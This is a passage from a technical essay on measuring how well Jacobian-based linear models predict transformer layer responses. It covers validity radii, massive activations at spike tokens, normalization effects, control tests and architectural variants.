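cancels the linear term, so it shrinks with slope 2 for a smooth layer even if someone has computed the Jacobian incorrectly. At a kink it shrinks with slope 1. For example, the function |x| has a response slope of exactly 1 at x = 0, but no single line fits both sides. The difference

(F(x + ru) − F(x − ru))/(2r)

approaches Ju as r shrinks, which provides a direct check on the Jacobian code.

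Fitted exponents are rarely exactly 2. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) tests a linear model of the effect of small changes to a training batch, rather than a transformer layer, and its median error exponent was 1.921. At a perturbation scale of 1, 87.5% of the tested changes met the study's validity criterion on computer code, but only 37.5% and 41.7% did on two ordinary text datasets. So an exponent near 2 is good evidence that the derivative is right, but it doesn't show how large a change can be before the linear model becomes unreliable.

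### Reading off the validity radius

Dividing the remainder by the response gives the relative error, E(r)/R(r). The validity radius is the first size, counting up from the smallest above the rounding floor, at which this error exceeds the tolerance, even if the error falls back below the tolerance at larger sizes. In the example above, a 10% tolerance gives a radius of 0.13 for positive steps and 0.084 for negative ones. A test that uses a single radius should use the smaller one.

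Where the slopes are 1 and 2, the relative error is proportional to r, so if it is 2% at r = 6.4, it should be 10% at r = 32. This extrapolation can check the measured radius but can't replace the measurement, because the slopes may change before the error reaches the tolerance.

The radius depends on direction, so it's worth sweeping a few dozen directions and reporting the lowest radii along with the median. Directions that the layer nearly erases belong in a separate group.

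A mathematical upper bound on the remainder is usually a poor substitute for a sweep. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares such a bound with a sampled estimate in a synthetic four-layer transformer. The estimate was at most 1.33% of the bound, even after being multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. Without that factor, the bound was more than 100 times the largest remainder sampled. The bound also grows in proportion to r instead of r², so the relative error it allows doesn't shrink with the step size. Sampling, however, can underestimate the remainder because it can miss the worst direction.

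### Four studies that vary the size

These studies perturbed the internal states of language models at several sizes, but only the first reports the remainder of a Jacobian's prediction.

| Study | Main model | Perturbation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrawala and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The previous layer's contribution, times −0.5 to 0.5 | Error of the Jacobian over one layer |
| *Chaos in reason* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | A small change around one token's embedding | Size of the change at later layers |
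| Jing and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Noise added to every token after one layer | Drift at later layers, relative to the states |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B | A rotation of the last token's state | Distance moved at the second-to-last layer |

### About 5% error over one layer

Patrawala and colleagues took 46 random cases in which a layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. Let a be the previous layer's contribution and b(Δ) the next layer's contribution when its input changes by Δ. They set Δ = αa, with α from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and computed

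err(Δ) = ‖b(Δ) − b(0) − JΔ‖ / ‖b(Δ) − b(0)‖

where J is the Jacobian of the contribution. This is the relative error defined above, and because it leaves out the skip connection, an easy copy of the input can't lower it.

The reported error is around 5% for |α| below 0.1, but the only grid value in that range is α = 0, where the relative error is 0/0. The 5% probably describes the values at ±0.1, or the lines drawn between the points. If so, and if the error is proportional to |α|, it would reach about 25% at ±0.5. An error that stayed at 5% down to the smallest sizes would be a warning sign, because the relative error of a correct Jacobian should shrink towards zero. Adding points such as 0.01 and 0.03 would show whether it does.

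Even with that ambiguity, this is the most direct evidence of the four that a Jacobian can predict a real layer's response to a change of useful size, but its scope is narrow. The start-of-text marker had no reversals in the Llama counts, so the 46 cases almost certainly leave out the most common spike token. Each case also tests only one direction.

That second limitation affects how they use the Jacobian. From its eigenvectors, they conclude that the next layer fully reverses some parts of the previous contribution and strengthens others by about half. This assumes the Jacobian describes how the layer handles the whole contribution, which corresponds to α = −1, twice as far as they tested. If the error kept growing in proportion, it would be about 50% at α = −1. The eigenvectors are therefore better evidence about small changes in a contribution than about the whole contribution.

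Including the skip connection can make the relative error larger or smaller. The skip connection is linear, so the remainder is the same with or without it, and only the denominator, the true change, differs. Suppose a layer cancels 90% of a perturbation. Its contribution changes by 0.9 times the size of the perturbation, but its whole output changes by only 0.1 times. A remainder that is 5% of the change in the contribution is therefore 45% of the change in the output. The 5% measures J's error as a model of the layer's computation, and the 45% measures its error in predicting what reaches later layers.

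### A response exponent of 1 is weak evidence

*Chaos in reason* follows small perturbations through all 28 layers of a model based on Qwen2.5. In the middle layers, the perturbation's size was proportional to its initial size r raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which agrees with the exponent of 1 expected from a linear response. The curve flattened at the smallest initial sizes, which the paper attributes to float16 rounding. The layer-by-layer results were qualitatively the same in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

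The trouble is that a skip connection alone gives an exponent of exactly 1. Suppose the layer's contribution responds in a completely nonlinear way, as the square of r, perpendicular to the skip connection's response and a tenth as large at r = 1. The total response is then

√(r² + 0.01r⁴)

which has a slope of 1.01 at r = 1 and even closer to 1 below it. A linear model of the contribution would miss all of its response, but an exponent with an uncertainty of 0.007 would hardly detect this.

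In the experiment, the perturbation grew rapidly over the first few layers. The skip connection can't cause that growth alone, so the contributions must have responded too, and the exponent suggests that their response was roughly proportional to r. But the test doesn't measure the direction of the response. The fitted constant is consistent in magnitude with the Jacobian norms measured in the same paper, but the comparison is rough because the norm gives the largest possible gain, not the gain along the tested direction. Plotting the remainder for the same runs would be much more informative.

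### The rise, plateau and fall through depth

In the same experiment, the perturbation grew in the early layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. *Chaos in reason* interprets the plateau as the stage where the model mixes information from the context, and the fall as the stage where it converges on its next word. Massive activations follow a similar pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, which also has 28 layers, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that they appear in layers 4 and 5 and vanish in layers 27 and 28.

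The first two stages have a plausible mechanism. If a massive value is proportional to the square of some input z, as in the accounts described earlier, a 0.1% change in z changes the massive value by about 0.2%. For a value of 2,557, that is about 5. A 0.1% change in an ordinary state of length 64 has length 0.064, so the change in one massive coordinate could be about 80 times larger. The skip connection would then carry that change through the middle layers.

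The fall is harder to explain this way. Normalization hides a change in the common scale of the massive values, so by the earlier calculation a layer that removes these values would subtract their usual amount, and something else would have to remove the change that remains.

The mechanism also requires that the perturbation reach a spike token. The paper describes perturbations around "a single token" without identifying it, but also refers to a setup that changes the embeddings of the whole prompt. If the token was an ordinary one late in the prompt, the perturbation couldn't have changed the massive activations at the first token. The model's size is another reason for caution, because it has only 1.5 billion parameters and *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest activations in the Qwen2.5 family grow with model size.

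The link to massive activations is therefore only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test. One could perturb the first token in one set of runs and a later, ordinary token in another, then measure the change at every layer separately in the massive coordinates and the bulk. If massive activations cause the plateau, the plateau should appear in the massive coordinates of spike tokens and mostly disappear when only later tokens are perturbed.

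### From growth to absorption

Jing and colleagues report a reversal in LLaMA-2-7B that depends on the size of the perturbation. They add noise after layer ℓ, then measure the drift at each later layer k:

𝓡ₖ = ‖h̃ₖ − hₖ‖_F / ‖hₖ‖_F

where hₖ holds the original states of all tokens and h̃ₖ the perturbed ones. With noise of relative size 10⁻², the drift grew after injection at early layers but shrank steadily after injection at middle and late layers, and the states also turned back towards their original direction. With noise of 10⁻⁴, the drift grew after injection at every layer shown (1, 12 and 24).

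The proposed explanation is that the network responds linearly to the small noise, which grows because the Jacobians being multiplied have gains above 1. Larger noise engages normalization, attention and the activation functions, which pull the states back. If this is right, then for noise of the size that pruning typically causes, a Jacobian gives the wrong sign for the change in drift.

The reversal does show that the response isn't linear across the whole range. In a linear network the ratio of final to initial drift would be the same at every size. But it doesn't show that the response is linear at 10⁻⁴. That would require the ratio to stay constant as the noise shrinks further, and rounding would prevent this. Suppose a network halves every perturbation, whatever its size, and rounding adds an independent error of 0.1% of the states' length:

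| Injected noise | Final drift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.51 |
| 0.3% | 0.18% | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 10 |

This hypothetical network has no nonlinear absorption, yet it shows the same reversal. The assumed error is typical of float16, the format used in the experiments, so rounding is a serious alternative explanation for the growth at 10⁻⁴.

The direction of the perturbation also helps distinguish growth caused by the Jacobian from growth caused by rounding. Islam and colleagues found that large perturbations, of size 0.1, grew more along directions where the Jacobian has large gains. Microscopic perturbations grew by similar and very large amounts along sensitive, insensitive and random directions. Growth at 10⁻⁴ should depend on direction and persist in float32 if it comes from Jacobians, but mostly vanish in float32 if it comes from rounding.

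### How spike tokens shift the crossover

Jing and colleagues scale their noise by the length of all the token states together. By the earlier calculation, nominal 1% noise in their 2,048-token texts is about 1.4% of an ordinary token's length on the plateau, or 3.6% if bulk values are 0.3. After layer 1, before the massive activations appear, the same noise is 1.0%.

Suppose every layer switched from growth to absorption when the noise reached 1.2% of an ordinary token's length. Nominal noise of 1% would then grow when injected at layer 1 but shrink when injected on the plateau. The difference between early and middle layers could therefore come partly from the choice of unit. The unit can't be the whole explanation, because Jing and colleagues also found substantial differences between neighbouring layers in the middle of the network, where the massive values hardly change.

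The crossover would also shift with the length of the text. If ordinary tokens switch at 1.2% and bulk values are 1, the crossover on the plateau is at a nominal size of about 0.8% for a text of 2,048 tokens and about 0.3% for a text of 128 tokens. A crossover reported in these units therefore depends on the texts as well as the layer.

Massive activations also affect the measured drift. When they disappear near the end of the model, the denominator falls by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6 under these assumptions, and the drift rises by the same factor even though the perturbation hasn't changed. This happens at every noise size, so it can't cause the reversal, but it should make absorption look weaker than it is. Jing and colleagues describe a steady fall in drift through depth, which suggests the jump is small in practice, perhaps because ordinary states have grown longer by then.

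Otherwise, spike tokens probably contribute little. One token in 2,048 receives about 0.05% of the noise's squared length, and normalization then shrinks its effect on the layer. Computing the noise and the drift from ordinary tokens alone would remove the problem with units. The spike tokens could have their own curve.

### Is the absorption real?

The evidence for absorption at 1% is stronger than the evidence for linear growth at 0.01%. Jing and colleagues used the ratio of final to initial drift to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. At 70% sparsity, this lowered the perplexity of one pruned LLaMA-2-7B model from 30.55 to 23.19, while a random correction of the same form raised it to 36.72. The benefit was smaller or absent in some other models, but a ratio that was mostly rounding noise probably wouldn't have helped this much.

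Other perturbations don't always shrink. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) changed the input in six ways and compared the resulting divergence at the start and end of each model. Divergence fell by 34% to 60% in Phi-3.5 and by 21% to 51% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B it fell by at most 5%, except when words were replaced with homophones, which gave a drop of 35% to 40%. These results are compatible with those of Jing and colleagues, because the changes enter at the first layer, where Jing and colleagues also found growth. But they suggest that absorption depends on the model and the kind of perturbation as well as its size.

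Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which of ten sentences had received an added vector. Its accuracy reached 88% when they added the vector at layer 2, but was no better than chance beyond layer 8. They attribute this partly to the remaining layers weakening the vector before the model can use it. However, they used the same absolute vector lengths at every layer, and states usually get longer with depth. The perturbations were therefore probably smaller relative to the state at later layers, which could also explain part of the decline.

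### Responses along six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim swept the angle of rotation instead of the length of an added vector. They rotated a state at layer 2 towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of them, and recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold. The threshold was half the smaller of the two maximum responses, and each curve was the median over 30 short prompts.

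In these experiments the response often starts with an activation plateau, where small perturbations have little effect, and then rises steeply. A plateau on ordinary axes can still be a line of slope 1 on logarithmic axes, so looking flat is not evidence for or against a local linear model.

They then fitted the model

response = Φ(w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ)

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the perturbation along the two directions, the weights w₁ and w₂ describe their sensitivity, and Φ is a function of one variable. The exponent p describes how the two directions combine, so it isn't the slope of a response curve. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

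| Kind of direction | How they chose it | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference between average states for contrasting prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The autoencoder's most active directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | Optimized to change a later layer as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired states | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
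| Principal component | Directions in which states vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | No preferred direction | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, and for other layers, thresholds and token positions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret a p above 2 as a sign that the model is more sensitive to directions that represent a concept than to mixtures of such directions.

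For a linear response, the squared length ‖Jv‖² is a quadratic function of v, which gives p = 2 if the two directions produce perpendicular responses. A p above 2 therefore suggests that no single Jacobian describes the response at these sizes. But with p = 2.42 and two equally sensitive directions, a perturbation towards an even mixture has to be only about 6% larger than p = 2 predicts to reach the threshold. A p of 2 would not show that the response is linear either, because Φ can have any shape, including a plateau followed by a steep rise.

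A linear response can also produce a p above 2 if the two directions partly cancel. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the responses to two equally sensitive directions. An even mixture then needs to be larger by a factor of

1/√(1 + c)

so a cosine of just −0.11 gives the same 6%. Their filter excludes pairs whose input directions overlap, but this doesn't guarantee perpendicular responses many layers later. If positive and negative cosines were equally common, the median p would still be close to 2, whereas the median for contrastive directions was 2.30. Cancellation alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the choice of directions favours negative cosines.

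Testing both signs would also show whether a linear response is partly cancelling or the model is less sensitive to mixtures. The experiment varied the mixture only between the positive ends of the two directions. If a linear response is partly cancelling, reversing one direction changes the sign of c, and the mixture then needs a smaller perturbation instead of a larger one. If the model is less sensitive to mixtures, both versions should need a larger one.

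## Run controls and repair a linear model that fails

A linear model can have an ideal response curve even if its low error comes from the skip connection or a few massive values. Five controls detect the most likely mistakes. The first three only rescore outputs the test has already produced, so it makes sense to run them first.

1. Subtract the skip connection and score the layer contribution alone. This exposes a model that is accurate only because it copies the input, the reason that linearity scores fall when researchers fit the contribution by itself.
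2. Compare with the identity map, which predicts that the output equals the input or, for a perturbation, that the output changes by exactly δ. This exposes a model that does no better than assuming the layer does nothing.
3. Score the massive coordinates and the bulk separately. This exposes a low total error that hides a bad prediction for nearly all the coordinates.
4. Perturb the massive coordinates on purpose, together and one at a time. This exposes a claim of linearity that holds only in the directions random noise reaches.
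5. Splice the linear model into the network and measure the loss. This exposes small errors that ruin the predictions, and also large errors that turn out to be harmless.

### An invented example with 1% error

The numbers in this example are invented. A spike token has one massive coordinate of 3,000 and a bulk of length 40. The layer does not change the massive coordinate and adds a vector of length 30 at a right angle to the bulk, so the new bulk has length 50. A linear map copies the input correctly and predicts a contribution of the right length, but 60 degrees away from the true one. Two vectors of length 30 that are 60 degrees apart differ by 30, so the map's error is 30.

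| What the score covers | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 30 / 3,000.4 | 1% |
| Contribution alone | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| Whole output, using the identity map | 30 / 3,000.4 | 1% |
| Massive coordinate | 0 / 3,000 | 0% |
| Bulk | 30 / 50 | 60% |

The map explains 99.99% of the output in squared terms, yet it does no better than copying the input. The bulk error (60%) is lower than the contribution error (100%) because the bulk still includes what the skip connection copies. Subtracting the skip connection is therefore still necessary when the bulk is scored separately.

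For the fourth control, suppose the contribution is proportional to the normalized bulk. Raising the massive coordinate by 10%, to 3,300, raises the divisor by about 10%, so the contribution shrinks from 30 to 27.3. If the massive value hardly varied in the texts used for fitting, the map has probably learned no effect of that coordinate on the bulk, and it predicts no change there. It then misses the whole change in the bulk, but its error is only 2.7 out of a total change of 300, or 0.9%.

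This map could still pass the fifth control. The next layer normalizes its input, and an error of 30 moves the normalized state by only 1% of its length. If nothing corrects the error, it becomes 60% of the state once a late layer removes the massive value. But at that point only the spike token's own next-word prediction depends heavily on its bulk. The spike token affects other tokens through attention, which works on normalized states, so the average loss might hardly change. Whether a 60% bulk error matters depends on what the linear model is for.

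### How to splice in a linear model

For a map fitted over many tokens, one can replace the layer and compare three losses:

share of loss recovered = (L_copy − L_linear) / (L_copy − L_original)

Here L_copy is the loss when the layer contributes nothing. If the loss is 2.0 with the original layer, 2.4 with the layer skipped and 2.1 with the linear map, the map recovers 75%. The ratio is unstable when skipping the layer barely raises the loss, so for such layers it's better to report the three losses. If the linear maps will replace several layers at once, the test should replace them together too, because Salfati's maps did far worse in sequence than alone.

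A local linear model needs a different test because it includes the true output F(x), so with no perturbation it reproduces the layer exactly and the loss can't change. One has to perturb the state, run the rest of the network once with the real layer and once with the linear model, and compare the two sets of predictions using KL divergence. The baseline is a third run in which the layer's contribution stays at its unperturbed value. Comparing losses alone is riskier here, since two different sets of predictions can have the same loss.

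Good results after splicing don't prove that the linear model is accurate, because later layers or a controller may correct its errors. Skifstad and colleagues tested their steering controller on jailbreak prompts and on Japanese inputs steered towards a reference from computer code. Their theoretical bound on tracking error loosened, which they attribute to larger linearization errors, but actual tracking stayed stable. That stability supports the controller but is only weak evidence that the Jacobians are accurate.

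### Four repairs

A linear model's failure on these controls often suggests how to repair it. No one has fully tested any of the four repairs below at a spike token.

| Repair | What experiments support | What only follows from the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hold massive coordinates at their means and linearize the bulk | Models keep working after the replacement | The accuracy of the resulting Jacobian |
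| Compute normalization exactly and linearize the rest | A related test in GPT-2, with a discouraging result | The gain at spike tokens |
| Use separate models for spike and ordinary tokens | The two types have very different states | The improvement in prediction |
| State a validity radius for each direction | A direction-by-direction test of one feed-forward network | How radii change at spike tokens |

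### Holding the massive coordinates at their means

Write the state as a massive part m and a bulk b, and let m̄ be the mean of m for that layer and type of token. The repaired model is

F(m, b + δ) ≈ F(m̄, b) + J_b δ

where J_b contains the columns of the Jacobian for the bulk, computed at (m̄, b). The massive coordinates can no longer dominate the fit, and they keep the divisor near its normal size, which setting them to zero would not do.

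Replacing massive activations with their means is nearly harmless in language models, and a stronger intervention does little harm in vision models. Some vision models have extra "register" tokens that correspond to no part of the image, and the massive activations in the largest model of one such family occur only in a register. Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced the entire state of every register with its average after every layer. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes.

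These experiments show that the outputs survive the replacement, but they don't measure the response to a perturbation. By calculation, the replacement typically shifts the divisor, and with it the normalized response of the spike token's bulk, by about 5.5% in LLaMA2-7B and 1.1% in LLaMA2-13B. The repair also can't be used to study changes in the massive coordinates, and it doesn't suit the layers that create or remove them.

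### Computing normalization exactly

Normalization is a short formula, so there's no need to approximate it. Let N be the normalization, G the attention or feed-forward step that follows, and A the Jacobian of G at N(x). Then

F(x + δ) ≈ x + δ + G(N(x)) + A(N(x + δ) − N(x))

A full layer needs this twice, once for each step.

The two-coordinate state (1, 7) from the section on normalization shows how much exact normalization can help. Suppose G squares the small normalized coordinate, and the large coordinate falls from 7 to 3.5. The small normalized value rises from 0.2 to 0.389, so its square rises by 0.111. The ordinary Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.039, an error of 65%. Exact normalization followed by a linear model of the square predicts 0.075, an error of 32%. The repair removes only the error from linearizing the divisor, so the remaining error comes from linearizing G.

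At a spike token, the repair should help most when the massive values change by a moderate amount. If they vanish, the normalized state turns by 89 degrees, and a Jacobian of attention or the feed-forward network is unlikely to remain valid over that distance. The repaired model is also no longer linear in x, so one can't multiply it through the layers or analyse its eigenvectors.

The best evidence on how much normalization matters comes from removing it. Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by a gradient, so it is a local linear model of the rest of the network. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) lists it among the methods that LayerNorm hinders, and shows that GPT-2 small can do without LayerNorm after some extra training. Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm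 at Inference Time*, extended this to every GPT-2 model, raising the largest model's loss by 0.03. Without LayerNorm, another method, which splits the final scores into contributions from individual components, became exact, but attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate.

This suggests that attention and the feed-forward network caused most of the linearization error in GPT-2, and that exact normalization would have helped little. It is less informative about spike tokens, because an average over many swaps could hide a large improvement at the first token. The extra training may also have changed how nonlinear the other steps are.

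Freezing the divisor, as Golden's detached Jacobian does, leaves out the rescaling of the other coordinates, so it cannot substitute for this repair.

### Separate models for spike and ordinary tokens

In the running example, a change in the bulk comes out of normalization 46 times as large at an ordinary token as at a spike token. One matrix can't describe both, so the obvious repair is to use one matrix for ordinary tokens and another for spike tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how much this improves the prediction of perturbations.

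The rule for choosing between the models depends on the layer. On the plateau, the largest value in the state identifies a spike token. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that future spike tokens have values of ordinary size just before the layer that creates massive activations. The rule there has to use the direction of the normalized state, because spike tokens align with the direction that triggers the large output. Neither model covers a perturbation that moves a state across the boundary between spike tokens and other tokens.

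There are usually too few spike tokens to fit a full matrix, but computing a Jacobian takes only one state. Another option is to treat the spike token's contribution as a constant. Any Jacobian computed at a spike token has to beat this constant baseline.

### A validity radius for each direction

Sometimes the layer really is nonlinear in a few directions, and the right repair is to state where the linear model stops working. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates what a direction-by-direction test can find. It trains sparse autoencoders on the input and output of a feed-forward network and encourages the Jacobian between their learned directions to have few large entries. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the Jacobian nearly exactly predicted the effect of large changes for 97.7% of 10 million pairs of one input direction and one output direction.

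Part of that high share comes from the method, because ordinary sparse autoencoders gave noticeably fewer linear pairs. A pair would also count as linear if the input direction had no effect on the output direction, since a slope of zero would predict the output perfectly. The share among pairs with a substantial effect would therefore be useful to know.

Radii measured along single directions don't determine the radius along a combination of them. The function x₁x₂ has a Jacobian of zero at (0, 0), so its linear model there is exact for steps of any size along either axis. But a step of 1 along both axes at once changes the function by 1, while the linear model predicts no change. Gated feed-forward networks also multiply two factors, so a test that changes one direction at a time can make them look more linear than they are. It therefore helps to test some combined directions too, especially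 those that will occur when the linear model is used.

### Explicit attention biases

Besides repairing the linear model, one can change the transformer to check whether the linearity result depends on massive activations. This requires models that match in quality but differ in their massive activations.

Sun and colleagues (2024) built such a pair. They suspected that models create massive activations to obtain a constant term in attention, so they supplied one directly. Each attention head gets an extra key k′ and value v′, which the model learns in training and which don't depend on the text:

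Attention = softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′]/√d) [V; v′]

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the real tokens, and d is the size of each vector. Sun and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with an extra token at the start of every text, and one with these biases. All three performed equally well at convergence, but massive activations disappeared only in the version with biases, where the largest values grew gradually with depth. They note that they tested only a small GPT-2.

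The result did not hold for a larger model of a different design. Owen and colleagues trained billion-parameter LLaMA models using the biases and two other methods. These were dynamic tanh, which replaces the normalization layers, and target variance rescaling, which keeps the spread of the weights near a fixed value during training. The ratios below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded medians.

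| Version | Largest value | Median | Ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Attention biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 490 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,180 | 52.5% |
| Biases and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 230 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic tanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

Owen and colleagues conclude that the biases failed, because the largest value did not fall. But the biased model's other values grew, so its ratio no longer meets their threshold of 1,000. The ratio matters more for a linearity test, because it determines how far the massive coordinates dominate the divisor and the score.

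In GPT-2 they confirmed that the biases shrink massive activations, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, throughout training. Equal loss therefore doesn't show that two versions are equally good. Attention also stayed concentrated, mostly on the extra key, so comparing this model with the standard one would show the effect of removing massive activations while keeping something like an attention sink.

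### Peri-LN

Peri-LN normalizes what goes into each attention or feed-forward step and also what comes out:

x′ = x + Norm(Module(Norm(x)))

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Peri-LN*. They trained models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, each with five random seeds. The Peri-LN models' average benchmark scores were about 2 to 3 percentage points higher than those of the pre-norm models. The magnitude and variance of the states grew exponentially with depth in the pre-norm models and much more slowly in the Peri-LN models.

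*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves part of this. With Peri-LN, the average magnitude of the state grows at most in proportion to the number of layers. For pre-norm models trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the corresponding upper bound grows exponentially, but real states may grow more slowly.

Both works measure averages over many coordinates, but a single coordinate can still become massive. In a model as wide as LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1 can add at most √4,096, or 64, to one coordinate at each step, for a total of at most 4,096 over the 64 steps of a 32-layer model. Peri-LN therefore rules out a sudden jump into the thousands unless the learned scales are large, but it permits a slow climb. Owen and colleagues saw a slow climb in several Gemma models, which use normalization on both sides. They found no massive activations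 in OLMo 2, which Kim and colleagues also list as using Peri-LN. So the placement of normalization alone doesn't determine whether a model has massive activations.

Peri-LN also does not guarantee a more linear layer, because its output normalization is another nonlinear step for the Jacobian to approximate. The normalization removes the length of the module's output, so doubling that output barely changes what the module adds to the residual stream.

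A score on the whole output would also favour the pre-norm models. Kim and colleagues found that after training, the states in those models are more alike from layer to layer, so copying a layer's input as the prediction of its output works better there.

### Ledger Residuals

Another idea is that massive activations arise because the residual stream holds both intermediate work and the final answer. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this with Ledger Residuals, a design that splits the stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from the first part but can only add to the second, and by the end of training the model predicts from the second part alone. If the idea were right, the second part should stay free of massive activations.

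Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and matched them for loss. The table shows the larger size. The ratio is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. The concentration is the largest coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens. Their product is a rough measure of the largest coordinate's size at the first token, relative to a typical coordinate.

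| Version | Ratio | Concentration | Rough size at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 29 |
| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Ledger, protected part | 7.0 | 3.36 | 24 |
| Ledger with a stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 | 30 |

The outlier came back in the protected part, on the same coordinate as in the erasable part. Increasing the penalty for adding to the protected part concentrated the outlier further. The 160-million-parameter model showed the same pattern. Vemula concludes that massive activations serve some function, and that the model rebuilds them in whichever part it uses to produce its answer.

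The result counts against the two-jobs explanation, but the values that returned are only about 24 times the typical size, far below the usual threshold of 1,000 for a massive activation. In the standard model, the outlier is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension as defined here. Vemula also acknowledges that the magnitudes are modest and that each version had only one training run. Still, the result is a reason to search every stream of a new architecture for massive activations. A local linear model of this design would also need to cover both parts, because each layer reads a mixture of them.

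### The missing comparison

These architecture studies report loss, benchmark scores, activation sizes, gradients, attention patterns or the effect of storing weights at lower precision, but none measured local linearity. No published study appears to have measured the remainder in models that differ only in how they handle massive activations.

Skifstad and colleagues come closest to a comparison across architectures. They report Jacobian scores for Gemma-2-2B, which uses Peri-LN, and for Llama and Qwen models, which use pre-norm. But these models also differ in training data, size and much else. The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm provide a better-controlled comparison, but it tests attribution patching across many layers.

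The 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues (2026) would suit a direct test. Besides the standard and Peri-LN versions described earlier, they include one that normalizes the output of each step but normalizes the input only for queries and keys. Its largest activation is 92, against 3,818 in the standard model, with perplexities of 10.0 and 10.1 respectively. Other models can be compared that share an architecture but differ in training settings. Without weight decay the largest activation reached 12,275, at a perplexity of 10.4, and changing one optimizer setting lowered it to 2,832 with no change in perplexity.

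The earlier calculations predict that the same perturbation of the first token's bulk will move its normalized state further and leave a larger relative error when the massive activations are smaller. Results for ordinary tokens should differ much less. If they differ just as much, something other than the divisor must be responsible.

An easier control is to run the same linearity test on a single set of weights, with and without the start-of-text marker. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the text began with this marker. Perplexity gets worse without it, so a difference in linearity could also come from running the model in a way it wasn't trained for.

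### What a linearity result should report

- The model, layer, number format and text length, and whether the texts begin with a start-of-text marker.
- The massive coordinates, the tokens that carry them, and their means and standard deviations at that layer.
- The kind of linearity tested and, for a Jacobian, which tokens were present and which could change.
- The direction and length of each perturbation, with both signs, and how far it moved the normalized state.
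- The error as a share of the true change in the contribution, separately for massive coordinates and bulk, and for spike and ordinary tokens.
- The error of the identity map on the same perturbations.
- The tolerance, with the median and lowest validity radius over the directions tested.
- The change in loss or predictions after splicing, and the number of layers replaced.
- Any repair, including the values it held fixed.
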